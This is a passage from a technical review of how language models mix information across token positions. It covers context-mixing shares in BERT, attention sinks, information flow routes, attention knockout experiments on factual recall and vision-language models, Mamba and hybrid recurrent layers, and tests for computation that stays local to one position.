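Nearly all of the drop comes from the residual connection. An earlier method, by Abnar and Zuidema, assumed that attention and the residual connection matter equally, which gives a share of about 48 percent. The real share is much lower because the attention output is much shorter than the old state. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the attention output is short because the value and output matrices together tend to shrink vectors, to roughly 0.88 of their length in BERT-base, and because the largest attention weights often fall on tokens whose transformed vectors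 are already short.

The share varies widely and tends to be higher where a position needs context, even though an average of 16 or 19 percent suggests weak coupling. In BERT's middle and later layers, it was 19 to 30 percent at positions holding the mask symbol, which has no word of its own to preserve, compared with 15 to 20 percent overall. Positions with common words such as "the" took in more context than positions with rare words, though not in the smaller versions of BERT. The share was also higher in early layers than in late ones. Models with few layers had higher shares too, with 37 percent in BERT-tiny and 15 percent in BERT-large.

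A vector's length also doesn't measure its direction, which affects how strongly later layers respond to it. A short vector can therefore change the prediction while a long one has no effect.

The 2021 measure also stops before the feed-forward sublayer, which can amplify some of what attention has already mixed in. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to the whole layer and included two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. It ranked all pairs of positions by contribution before and after the feed-forward step. The average change in ranking, measured as one minus the rank correlation, was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. But the residual connection and layer normalisation that followed undid much of the reordering. In most layers, the vector carried by the residual connection was more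 than twice as long as the feed-forward output.

*Value Zeroing*, a method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero in one layer, leaves the keys and queries unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at every position. The change in position $i$'s output measures how much it depends on that token. This measure includes the effect of the feed-forward sublayer and doesn't require splitting up the non-linear step. However, because the attention weights stay fixed, it still misses influence through the key channel.

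### Recent decoder models

These shares come from bidirectional models from 2018 and 2019. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) seems to have the closest measurement on a recent decoder. It reports the ratio of the attention output's length to the residual stream's length at each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. This ratio isn't a mixing share, because the attention output includes what a position takes from itself.

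Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a chosen position and all earlier positions, then measured how much the computation at later positions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly changed it, except for some layers at the very top. Yet the second-half layers mattered for the prediction at their own position. If this result holds beyond the ten mathematics problems tested, later positions in such a model are coupled to earlier ones mostly through states in the first half of the network.

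*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) breaks down where attention weight goes in Mistral-7B, a decoder with 1,024 heads, excluding tokens that merely absorb attention. About half goes to the position's own token and to tokens within a few dozen places, including 8.1 percent to the preceding token and 18.1 percent to those two to eight places back. Another 17.3 percent goes to function words at least 65 places back. Only 1.7 percent goes to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one, which a head needs to continue a repeated phrase. These are averages of raw weights over 102,400 positions, so a connection that matters only when a phrase repeats will have a small average even if it decides the next word whenever it is active.

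### Attention sinks

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sets aside *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention but pass on little content. A sink is usually the first token of the input, which in many models is a special symbol that marks the beginning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80 percent of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to this symbol.

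Softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, so a head can't give every position zero weight, but it can come close to doing nothing by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is short. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning symbol. Of the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning symbol has the shortest.

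They argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions alike, as in the particle models described earlier. To show how sinks slow this down, Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on coupling across all $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_i^{L}}{\partial x_j^{0}}\right\|\;\le\; C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes } j\to i}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\bar a^{\,l}$$

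The constant $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. The sum runs over every route from $j$ to $i$. For each route, $\bar a^{\,l}$ is the attention weight on its step at layer $l$, summed over heads, plus a term for the residual connection if the route stays at the same position. The weights along a route multiply, so small reductions compound. If sinks take 80 percent of every head's attention and the rest keeps its proportions, the term for a route with three attention connections falls by a factor of $5^3$, or 125.

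This is a limit on the coupling rather than an estimate of it, and the derivation again holds the attention weights fixed. Experiments give it some support. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions when they had removed the beginning symbol. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and common in those trained on longer texts, although all the models reached similar losses. In the Llama 3.1 family, the proportion of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 rises with size, from 46 percent at 8 billion parameters to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion.

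The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. In another training run, the beginning symbol always came first. Removing it afterwards eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model had largely stopped working. Changes may spread further in a model that is malfunctioning for any reason. The training runs don't have this problem. They also show that the symbol isn't essential for forming a sink, since models trained without one still formed a sink at whatever token came first.

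If the argument is right, training pushes large models towards weak average coupling. But a weak average can hide strong coupling at a few tokens. The apostrophe head, for example, has coupling close to zero for most tokens and strong coupling for the few that follow an apostrophe.

### Small shares over many layers

Small shares can add up over many layers, as in the earlier 24-layer example. If RoBERTa's 16 percent simply compounded over 12 layers, a position would keep $0.84^{12}$, or about 12 percent, of its own content. With BERT's 19 percent, it would keep about 8 percent.

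This assumes that every layer takes the same share, that the feed-forward sublayers don't change the proportions, and that the content a position receives from other positions includes none of its own earlier content. The last assumption is false for BERT, where position 5 can read from position 9 after position 9 has read from position 5. It holds under a causal mask, which prevents such loops.

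Brunner and colleagues used derivatives to measure how much each position's state in BERT-base still depends on its own input token. For each position and layer, they computed how sensitive the state was to each input token, then divided the sensitivity to the position's own token by the total over all tokens. The median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth.

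The final figure is close to the 8 percent that compounding gives, but this is probably a coincidence. Compounding would leave 81 percent after one layer and 29 percent after six. Part of the difference comes from how the two methods add up the context. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the vectors from other positions and take the length of the total, so vectors in different directions partly cancel. Brunner and colleagues take a length for each token and sum the lengths. For 57 vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the first method gives about 7.5 and the second gives 57.

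Even so, a position's own token remained easy to identify. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the final states back to the input vectors and recovered 93 percent of tokens by picking the nearest token in the same sentence. In the last two layers, the position's own token was still the largest single contributor for about 70 percent of positions, because the rest of the influence was spread over dozens of other tokens.

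For decoders, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves a stronger result, that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. Given the states of all positions at some layer, one can recover the text exactly by trying each vocabulary item at the first position until the state matches, then doing the same at the second, and so on. So being able to recover a token doesn't show that little mixing has occurred. The theorem also implies that changing any earlier token almost surely changes the last position's state, though perhaps only slightly.

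### Information flow routes

Contributions at a single layer don't show which earlier positions a prediction drew on, because content can travel through several positions on the way. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) trace that content back from the prediction.

They treat the forward pass as a graph. Each position has two nodes per layer, one for its state after attention and one for its state after the feed-forward sublayer. The edges are the operations that connect them: attention from each readable position, the feed-forward step and the residual connection. Since the state at every node is a sum of the vectors arriving along its edges, the method can ask how much of the sum each vector accounts for. If $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$, the score of $z_j$ is

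$$\text{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\bigl(\|y\|_1-\|z_j-y\|_1,\;0\bigr)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each score by the total over all the vectors gives the *importance* of the edge. Attention gets one score for every head and source position, and Ferrando and Voita then add up the heads that connect the same two positions.

The algorithm starts tracing at the final position's last state. It keeps every edge into this node whose importance exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.04. It then moves to the nodes at the other ends of the kept edges and repeats the procedure until it reaches the input. The kept edges and the nodes they connect form the information flow route for that prediction.

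A sum of three vectors shows an important weakness in the proximity formula. Let $y=(4,0)$ be the sum of $(3,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$.

| Vector | Distance from $y$ | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | $1+0=1$ | $4-1=3$ | 100% |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | $3.5+0.5=4$ | $4-4=0$ | 0% |
| $(0.5,-0.5)$ | $3.5+0.5=4$ | $4-4=0$ | 0% |

The two short vectors together supply $(1,0)$, a quarter of $y$, but both score zero because each gains 0.5 for the entry that agrees with $y$ and loses 0.5 for the entry that doesn't. Their sum, scored as a single vector, has a proximity of 1 and an importance of 25 percent. If 1,000 positions supply that quarter instead, half of them with $(0.001,0.001)$ and half with $(0.001,-0.001)$, each still scores zero and the route includes none of them.

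A vector that points against the sum also scores zero, even though removing it would change the result. Many small contributions that point in the same direction as the sum may each fall below the threshold. Information flow routes can therefore make coupling look sparser than it is, particularly where a head combines weak evidence from a long stretch of text.

Adding the vectors from a group of positions before measuring them avoids some of this. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) splits the attention update by source position in the same way, but sums the terms from one span of the prompt into a single contribution. The researcher has to choose the span in advance.

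### Comparison with patching, and routes in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with results from activation patching, which applies the interchange interventions described earlier to one model component at a time. They mainly tested this on a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Patching studies compare this sentence with one that contains three different names, so they find the heads that matter for one sentence but not the other.

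The routes consisted largely of the heads that patching had found, but they also included several that patching had missed and that were active in nearly every example. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for the three-name sentences, these general-purpose heads disappeared. This makes sense because patching also cancels out components that the model uses for both sentences, such as heads that attend to the previous token.

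A second task showed how much patching results can depend on the comparison. The model had to complete a sentence about something that lasted from one year to a later one. When the contrast sentence had a starting year ending in 01, the relevant heads looked equally important in both versions, since the answer still had to exceed 01, but when the year ended in 00, they became less important in the contrast.

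Finding information flow routes requires only one forward pass and no contrasting sentence. On 50 examples of the indirect-object task, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method.

The method was fast enough for Ferrando and Voita to study Llama 2-7B on 1,000 ordinary sentences from the web. Heads that take most of their content from the previous token were by far the most important in their layers, and heads that merge word pieces also ranked high in the lower layers. Attention heads exceeded the threshold more often near the bottom of the network than near the top. For function words, the pattern of important components was regular enough to identify the word's part of speech, but it varied much more for nouns and verbs. Some heads that hardly mattered on general text became the most important for addition, and others were active mainly on code or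 non-English text.

The first full stop in a text was almost completely isolated. In most layers, every attention head and feed-forward sublayer added almost nothing to the residual stream at that position. Until the last three layers, later tokens attended to it as they did to the beginning symbol. This happened even when the full stop didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports something similar in Mistral-7B. By layer 2, the states at the beginning symbol and the first newline have norms hundreds of times the median, while the states at later newlines have ordinary norms.

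### How well the routes predict interventions

A July 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, presents information flow routes as faster and more objective than patching, for the reasons Ferrando and Voita gave. A benchmark from the year before is less favourable. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used each method to rank a model's connections by importance. They kept the top-ranked connections, replaced the values on the rest with values from a contrasting input, and checked how closely the model's preference for the right answer matched that of the intact model. They repeated this with different proportions kept, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. The score is the average mismatch, so zero is best.

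| Task and model | Random ranking | Information flow routes | Best-performing gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The gradient method in the last column estimates the effect of each replacement from derivatives at several points between the two inputs, and did best on average across the benchmark. Information flow routes did better than a random ranking in 8 of the 11 combinations of task and model, but worse on the indirect-object task in the two larger models. So the agreement with patching that Ferrando and Voita found in GPT-2 Small did not extend to those larger models.

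The test puts the routes at somewhat of a disadvantage because it rewards a method for finding what distinguishes two inputs, while the routes also include everything the model needs for both. Mueller and colleagues also had to adapt the method to their format, in which the nodes are whole components such as heads, not token positions. The low scores are therefore more about which parts of the model matter than about which token positions matter. To find out whether a prediction depends on the positions along a route, one has to block the attention connections between them and see whether the prediction changes.

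## Cutting attention connections to test what positions need from each other

*Attention knockout* tests whether a prediction depends on particular attention connections. The experimenter blocks those connections, runs the model again and compares the new prediction with the original.

### How a knockout works

The experimenter picks a receiving position $i$, a set $B$ of positions whose connections to $i$ will be cut, and a *window* of consecutive layers. In every head of those layers, they set $i$'s scores for the positions in $B$ to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. The rest of the model runs as usual. $B$ can be a single token, a word or, as a later section describes, a whole sentence.

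Suppose a head originally gave the positions in $B$ a total weight of $A$. The softmax makes the remaining weights add up to one again, so each of them grows:

$$a'_{i,j}=\frac{a_{i,j}}{1-A}\;\;\text{for } j\notin B,\qquad a'_{i,j}=0\;\;\text{for } j\in B$$

If the head puts 0.6 of its attention on a name, 0.3 on the first token and 0.1 on the current position, blocking the name raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25.

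Let $\bar v_B$ be the average value in $B$ and $\bar v_R$ the average value at the remaining positions, both weighted by attention. The knockout changes the head's weighted average by $A(\bar v_R-\bar v_B)$, while the contribution of $B$ is $A\bar v_B$, whatever the other positions hold. A position can therefore contribute a lot but have almost no knockout effect if other positions supply the same content. A knockout also measures the effect on the prediction, including the response of all later layers, instead of the length of a vector.

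### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed the method to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They treated "Beats Music" as the subject and the remaining words as the relation. They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 model and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. For every layer, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject, the relation or itself across a window of layers around it, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J.

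Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent of its original value. Blocking its attention to the relation lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information from the relation first and from the subject later, even in sentences where the subject comes first.

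Geva and colleagues then blocked the last position in GPT-2 from attending to any subject token except one. The prediction usually stayed the same if the subject's final token remained available, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent if only an earlier token did. The causal mask explains this, since only the final token of a name can attend to the whole name.

Geva and colleagues examined the state at the subject's final token by multiplying it by the matrix that normally produces the model's output scores and taking the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items. In the upper layers, nearly half of these were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The average of the subject's input embeddings gave only 4 percent in GPT-2, so the model adds most of these associations as it runs, a process the researchers call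 enrichment. Setting the feed-forward outputs at the subject's final token to zero for ten early layers reduced the share of related words by about 88 percent. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

Attention at the last position then extracts the relevant fact. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 sentences, the predicted word was the top vocabulary item in the last position's attention update in at least one layer. This fell to 30 percent when the last position could not attend to the subject. The predicted word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention does more than copy the most prominent word. Enrichment also matters, because replacing the subject's state with a version from an early layer cut the extraction rate by up to half.

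The direct coupling between the subject and the last position is strong, but sparse and fairly brief. A researcher could explain much of the subject position's development in the early layers without looking at other positions, but would miss the fact that determines the answer if they studied only the last position.

### Other languages

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B with facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They marked the relation words by hand instead of including every word outside the subject, and used windows of six layers. Blocking either the subject or the relation caused large drops in layers 10 to 20, with a very similar pattern in English and the other languages. Because they give the same range of layers for both, the result is stronger evidence that these connections matter than it is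 for the order in which they matter.

The separation into stages may not hold in all models. In experiments on XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that information from outside the subject reached the final position throughout the layers. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the feed-forward sublayers also played a prominent role in extracting the answer, a step Geva and colleagues had attributed mainly to attention.

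### Control knockouts in the same layers

A drop after a knockout is more convincing if blocking other connections in the same layers has little effect. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) ran such controls on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a marker token followed by a short name and a description. The model scores each option from the state at its marker.

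They moved each name to another option's description, so "billing", for example, might appear next to a description of technical problems. The description determined the right answer, but a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 66.9 percent of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16.2 percent. Accuracy on the original questions fell only from 90.3 to 90.0 percent.

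As controls, Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from reading the question, the text to be classified or the other options, and blocked names and descriptions from reading each other. None of these blocks changed the rate of following the name by more than 5.9 percentage points in any four-layer window. By contrast, blocking the markers from reading the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate from 75.0 to 90.6 percent on two types of question not used to choose the layers.

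The questions were synthetic and the model is unusual, so the layer numbers may not apply elsewhere. But the controls show that cutting one kind of connection can change the answer when cutting others in the same layers does not. Attention weights were a poor substitute for knockouts, since a head's weight on the names had almost no correlation with the effect of removing that head (0.01 over 448 heads).

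### The layer after which blocking no longer matters

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn an image into a span of tokens within the text. They used a cumulative knockout, which blocked all text positions from reading the image from a chosen starting layer onward. They then looked for the starting layer at which half of the answers that depended on the image survived.

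This was at about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 13 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. In Gemma 4 12B, it was at about layer 22 of 48 on both sets of questions tested. By then, the text positions usually hold the image information needed for a multiple-choice answer, so an analyst could ignore the image positions only from that point on.

### Weight that moves to other tokens

The softmax redistributes the blocked weight to other positions, so a prediction may get worse because of what the head takes from those positions instead. This matters less if most of the weight moves to an attention sink, because the head then passes on little content, which is close to what the experimenter intended. But if the experimenter blocks the sink itself, its weight moves to tokens with real content.

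Geva and colleagues had this problem. Blocking the first position usually lowered the probability substantially, whichever token stood there. When they repeated the main experiment without blocking the first position, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. For the relation in GPT-J, the drop in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 percent to under 5 percent. The two peaks still appeared in the same order.

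Up to a third of the best-known figure may therefore come from removing an attention sink. Some of the difference could still be a real effect of blocking the subject, since the first token was sometimes part of it. It seems sensible to leave the first position readable in any knockout. Value Zeroing, described earlier, avoids the problem by leaving the attention weights unchanged.

### Information that travels through a third position

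A knockout cuts only the attention connections the experimenter selects. If the last position can't attend to the subject directly, it may still get information about the subject from a position in between that attended to the subject in an earlier layer.

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about one image while five irrelevant images were also in the input. The model answered 4,118 questions correctly both with and without the irrelevant images, but got 2,323 wrong that it had answered correctly with the relevant image alone. The researchers then blocked different attention connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28.

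| Blocked connections | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images to the answer position | 3% | 2% |
| Irrelevant images to all text positions | 47% | 5% |
| Irrelevant images to all positions | 56% | 5% |
| All earlier positions to each image | 10% | 57% |

The second row shows that the irrelevant images strongly affect the answer, mostly through the words of the question, which the answer position then attends to. The first row alone would make this effect look very small. A small knockout effect is therefore evidence that the direct connection between two positions is weak, but they may still be strongly coupled through other positions. Testing the whole coupling requires blocking the sending position from every later position, as in the third row.

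### The width of the window

Information can also move between positions before the window begins. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and block several layers at once to reduce it, but the size of the drop then depends on how many layers they block.

Across windows of 1 to 21 layers, wider windows gave larger drops, and the relation peak stayed in earlier layers than the subject peak. The exception was a one-layer window in GPT-2, where blocking the relation had no noticeable effect, perhaps because several layers read it. In Laya, blocking the names in layer 16 alone lowered the rate of following them by 41 points, compared with 51 points for layers 14 to 17.

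So the location of a peak is more informative than its height, though it is only approximate. A nine-layer window centred on layer 20 covers layers 16 to 24, and the critical reading could happen at any of them. Windows with the same number of layers are also not comparable across models. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) found in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* that nine-layer windows hurt their smallest models much more than the larger ones. Nine layers made up 37.5 percent of the smallest models, compared with 19 percent of the GPT-2 model that Geva and colleagues used.

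### States the model never meets in training

During training, a decoder head can read every earlier position, so a knockout may produce states that the later layers have never processed. The prediction could fail for that reason even if the blocked content was irrelevant. Wide windows make this more likely.

Two results suggest that the effects of cutting connections aren't just general damage. In Laya, control cuts to other connections in the same layers did little harm. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking the irrelevant images from the text made wrong answers right more often than it made right answers wrong, while general damage should do largely the opposite.

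Copying states between runs can also check the knockout results. Khan and colleagues copied marker states from the original questions into runs on the swapped ones. Before layer 13, this recovered less than 5 percent of the right option's lost lead in score, because the markers went on to read the wrong names. At layer 16, it recovered 70 to 90 percent, depending on the type of question. This matches the knockout results on when the markers read the names. For LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, Bhutani and colleagues found that blocking stopped mattering within about one layer of where pasting in clean image states stopped correcting answers. For Gemma 4, the two points were four layers apart on one set of questions and close together on the other.

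These checks don't remove the problem for every knockout. In the last row of the table above, blocking damaged 57 percent of the right answers. Image positions may need the earlier text and images, or the model may be unable to use images it has processed in isolation, and we can't determine which from this figure alone. Context-aware mean ablation, covered in the next section, can reduce the disturbance by substituting typical states instead of removing connections.

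### A fact stored at two positions

Suppose a text says at positions 3 and 40 that a box is red, and the model must name the box's colour at the end. One head at the last position gives a weight of 0.48 to each mention and 0.04 to the first token, which carries almost no content. Let the score for a colour be ten times the head's total weight on mentions of that colour, and let "red" and "blue" be the only possible answers.

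| Intervention | Score for "red" | Score for "blue" | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Block position 3 | 9.2 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Block position 40 | 9.2 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Block both | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Change position 3 to "blue" | 4.8 | 4.8 | 50% |

Neither single knockout has a visible effect, because the softmax moves nearly all the blocked weight to the other mention. But changing the state at position 3 halves the probability of "red", so the coupling is strong by the definition used here. An experimenter who ran only the single knockouts would wrongly conclude that the answer depends on neither position.

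Redundancy can also arise when later layers make up for what an earlier one lost. In each of seven models, Bhutani and colleagues found a range of layers where either clean image states or clean text states were enough to recover most answers. This range was 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA and 4.4 in Gemma 4. Within it, damaging only one of the two kinds of state would usually leave the answer intact.

Khan and colleagues also trained versions of Laya to ignore misleading names. In these versions, the markers still received information from the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed it. One version followed the name on only 11.2 percent of the swapped questions, and blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered this to 4.7 percent. When they blocked the descriptions instead, versions trained this way followed the name on 56 to 58 percent of questions.

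The remedy is to block positions in groups, but there are too many groups to try them all, since a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of positions. A test that needs fewer runs is to block all the candidates except one, as Geva and colleagues did with the subject tokens. In the example with the box, this would show that either mention is enough. Another option is to change the content of a position instead of blocking it, as in the last row of the table.

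### Recurrent layers

Attention knockout relies on a separate weight for each pair of positions. A recurrent layer instead merges each token, in order, into a running state of fixed size. Later positions receive information about earlier tokens only through that state, so there are no pairwise weights to edit. Mamba, a language model built from such layers, also passes each token through a convolution, which mixes it with a few preceding tokens, and then through a non-linear function.

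Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, concluded that these steps together make it hard to remove the information that one particular position has taken from another. So they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which hides the token from all later positions at once. They did this in windows of ten layers for 700 facts.

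Hiding the relation in the early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50 percent. Hiding the subject also lowered it, both in the early layers and in layers 43 to 48. Sharma and colleagues explain the early-layer drop by the need to combine the tokens of a name, and the later one by the transfer of the fact to later positions. These results resemble those for transformers, but the intervention also changes every position between the subject and the end, so it can't isolate the information that reaches the last position directly.

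Endy and colleagues argued that single connections can be cut in Mamba after all. The state-space part of a Mamba layer is equivalent to multiplying the inputs by a matrix with an entry for each pair of positions, so they cut connections by setting entries to zero. On 672 facts, blocking the subject in the later-middle layers hurt performance in both Mamba and GPT-2. But GPT-2 depended on the relation mostly in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on it in later ones. Mamba also lacked GPT-2's strong dependence on the first position.

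This method leaves the convolution in place, so a neighbouring token may still carry some of the blocked content. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last position from reading itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. A loss of information does not easily explain this rise.

Even a perfectly blocked entry would miss one kind of influence. *Sightline* (2026) gives the weight with which position $t$ reads position $s$ in one head of a Mamba-2 layer as

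$$K_{ts}=(C_t^{\top}B_s)\,\Delta_s\,\exp\!\Big(A\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\Big),\qquad A<0$$

Here $B_s$ controls what the layer writes at $s$, $C_t$ controls what it reads at $t$, and $\Delta_r$ is a step size it computes from token $r$. Every token between $s$ and $t$ appears in the exponent, so each one makes the state forget some of what came before. If a token has $|A|\Delta_r = 2$, only $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent, of the earlier content remains. That token can erase a fact even if no later position reads anything from it. A token in an attention layer also takes weight away from others, but to a first approximation this effect can't exceed the token's own weight.

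### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine the two designs. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes how these recurrent layers keep a state matrix and a short history for the convolution instead of a KV cache. A mask can keep two spans separate in the attention layers, but the recurrent state still passes through both. *Glance* (2026) had to work around this to process several continuations of the same text separately. In the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B, cutting every attention connection between two positions would leave 24 layers that could still carry information from one to the other. Bhutani and colleagues left Qwen3.5 out of their attention knockouts for this reason.

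In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) removed or replaced the output of whole groups of recurrent layers. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one item. Layer 19 is the first attention layer to find the answer. When they set the output of the three recurrent layers before it to zero, layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent because later attention layers recovered the answer.

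They then replaced the output of the same three layers, at the final position only, with the output from a prompt that asked about a different item. The model answered the other prompt's question in 99 percent of cases. As with the two mentions of the red box, replacement changed the answer even though removal had not. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and Granite-4.0-1B, later layers did not compensate for the removal, and removing the corresponding recurrent layers reduced accuracy to 13 percent and zero, respectively.

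## Computation that stays at one position

Knockouts show at which layers a prediction depends on other positions. In the remaining layers, the computation at a position may be independent of the other positions, in which case a researcher could study it as an isolated block.

### A test for local computation

The computation at a position is *local* over a range of layers if disturbing the states at all other positions in those layers leaves this position's result unchanged. The state at position $i$ after layer $m$ is a function of its own state at an earlier layer $l$ and of the states it can read on the way:

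$$x_i^{m}=F\bigl(x_i^{l};\;x_{-i}^{l},\,x_{-i}^{l+1},\dots,x_{-i}^{m-1}\bigr)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ stands for the states at all positions other than $i$. The experimenter replaces these states and checks whether $x_i^m$, or the model's prediction from it, changes by more than some tolerance. The starting state $x_i^l$ stays fixed and may already contain information from the whole text, so the test only shows whether position $i$ needs more information from other positions after layer $l$.

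A feed-forward sublayer acts on one position's vector at a time, but its output can still depend on other positions because attention may already have mixed information from other tokens into that vector. Finding the sublayer that produces a fact therefore shows where the last step happens, but not which positions that step depends on.

The outcome also depends on how the surrounding positions are disturbed. If a position's result stays the same when random vectors replace all the states around it, that is strong evidence that the computation is local. A changed result is weaker evidence that the position depends on the others, because the vectors may disrupt later layers just by being unlike their usual inputs, as with knockouts. Milder replacements, such as states from a similar text, avoid this problem but are a weaker test of locality.

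### Disturbing all earlier positions

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, ran this kind of test on three 32-layer models, Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, and on Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics. They left the current position alone and changed the states at all earlier ones from some layer $k$ onward. They did this in three ways:

- *Freezing* copies the earlier positions' states at layer $k$ to all higher layers, so the current position can still read them but they develop no further.
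- *Noise* replaces the states at layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffles the entries of each vector.
- *Skipping attention* removes the attention sublayers above layer $k$ altogether.

The tasks included naming the capitals of 194 countries, adding and subtracting single digits, and answering questions from SQuAD, where each answer is a span of text from a given paragraph. The table gives the approximate layer from which each change did no harm.

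| Task and model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, three models | 15 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 | 18 to 20 | 25 to 27 | 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | 25 | Always harmful | Always harmful |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 30 | Always harmful | Always harmful |
| Arithmetic, Llemma | 16 | Top 10% of layers | Always at chance level |

On the capitals task, freezing was harmless from about layer 15, but noise remained harmful for another five to ten layers. In those layers, the current position still depended on information from earlier positions, but that information was already there by about layer 15. The current position's computation was local, by the test above, only after layers 20 to 25.

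Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also swapped in states from another prompt. In "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from the same layer of a second run. When they made the swap at layers up to a certain point, the models answered "Paris". In the top third of the layers, the swap had no effect and the models answered "Rome". Both states come from real text, so unnatural vectors can't explain this result. But the swap alone doesn't show that the last position has stopped attending to earlier ones, since it could still get the country from the question mark, which received information from "Italy" in earlier layers. The noise test avoids this problem by disturbing every earlier position at once.

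A local phase isn't guaranteed. On SQuAD, Mistral matched its normal accuracy under freezing only from layer 30 of 32, and never under noise. A model that has to copy the exact words of an answer may need to attend to the paragraph until the late layers, though this doesn't explain why Llama 2 could stop sooner. Noise also overwrites the first token, which usually serves as an attention sink, so the noise results may overstate how much a position depends on the content of other positions.

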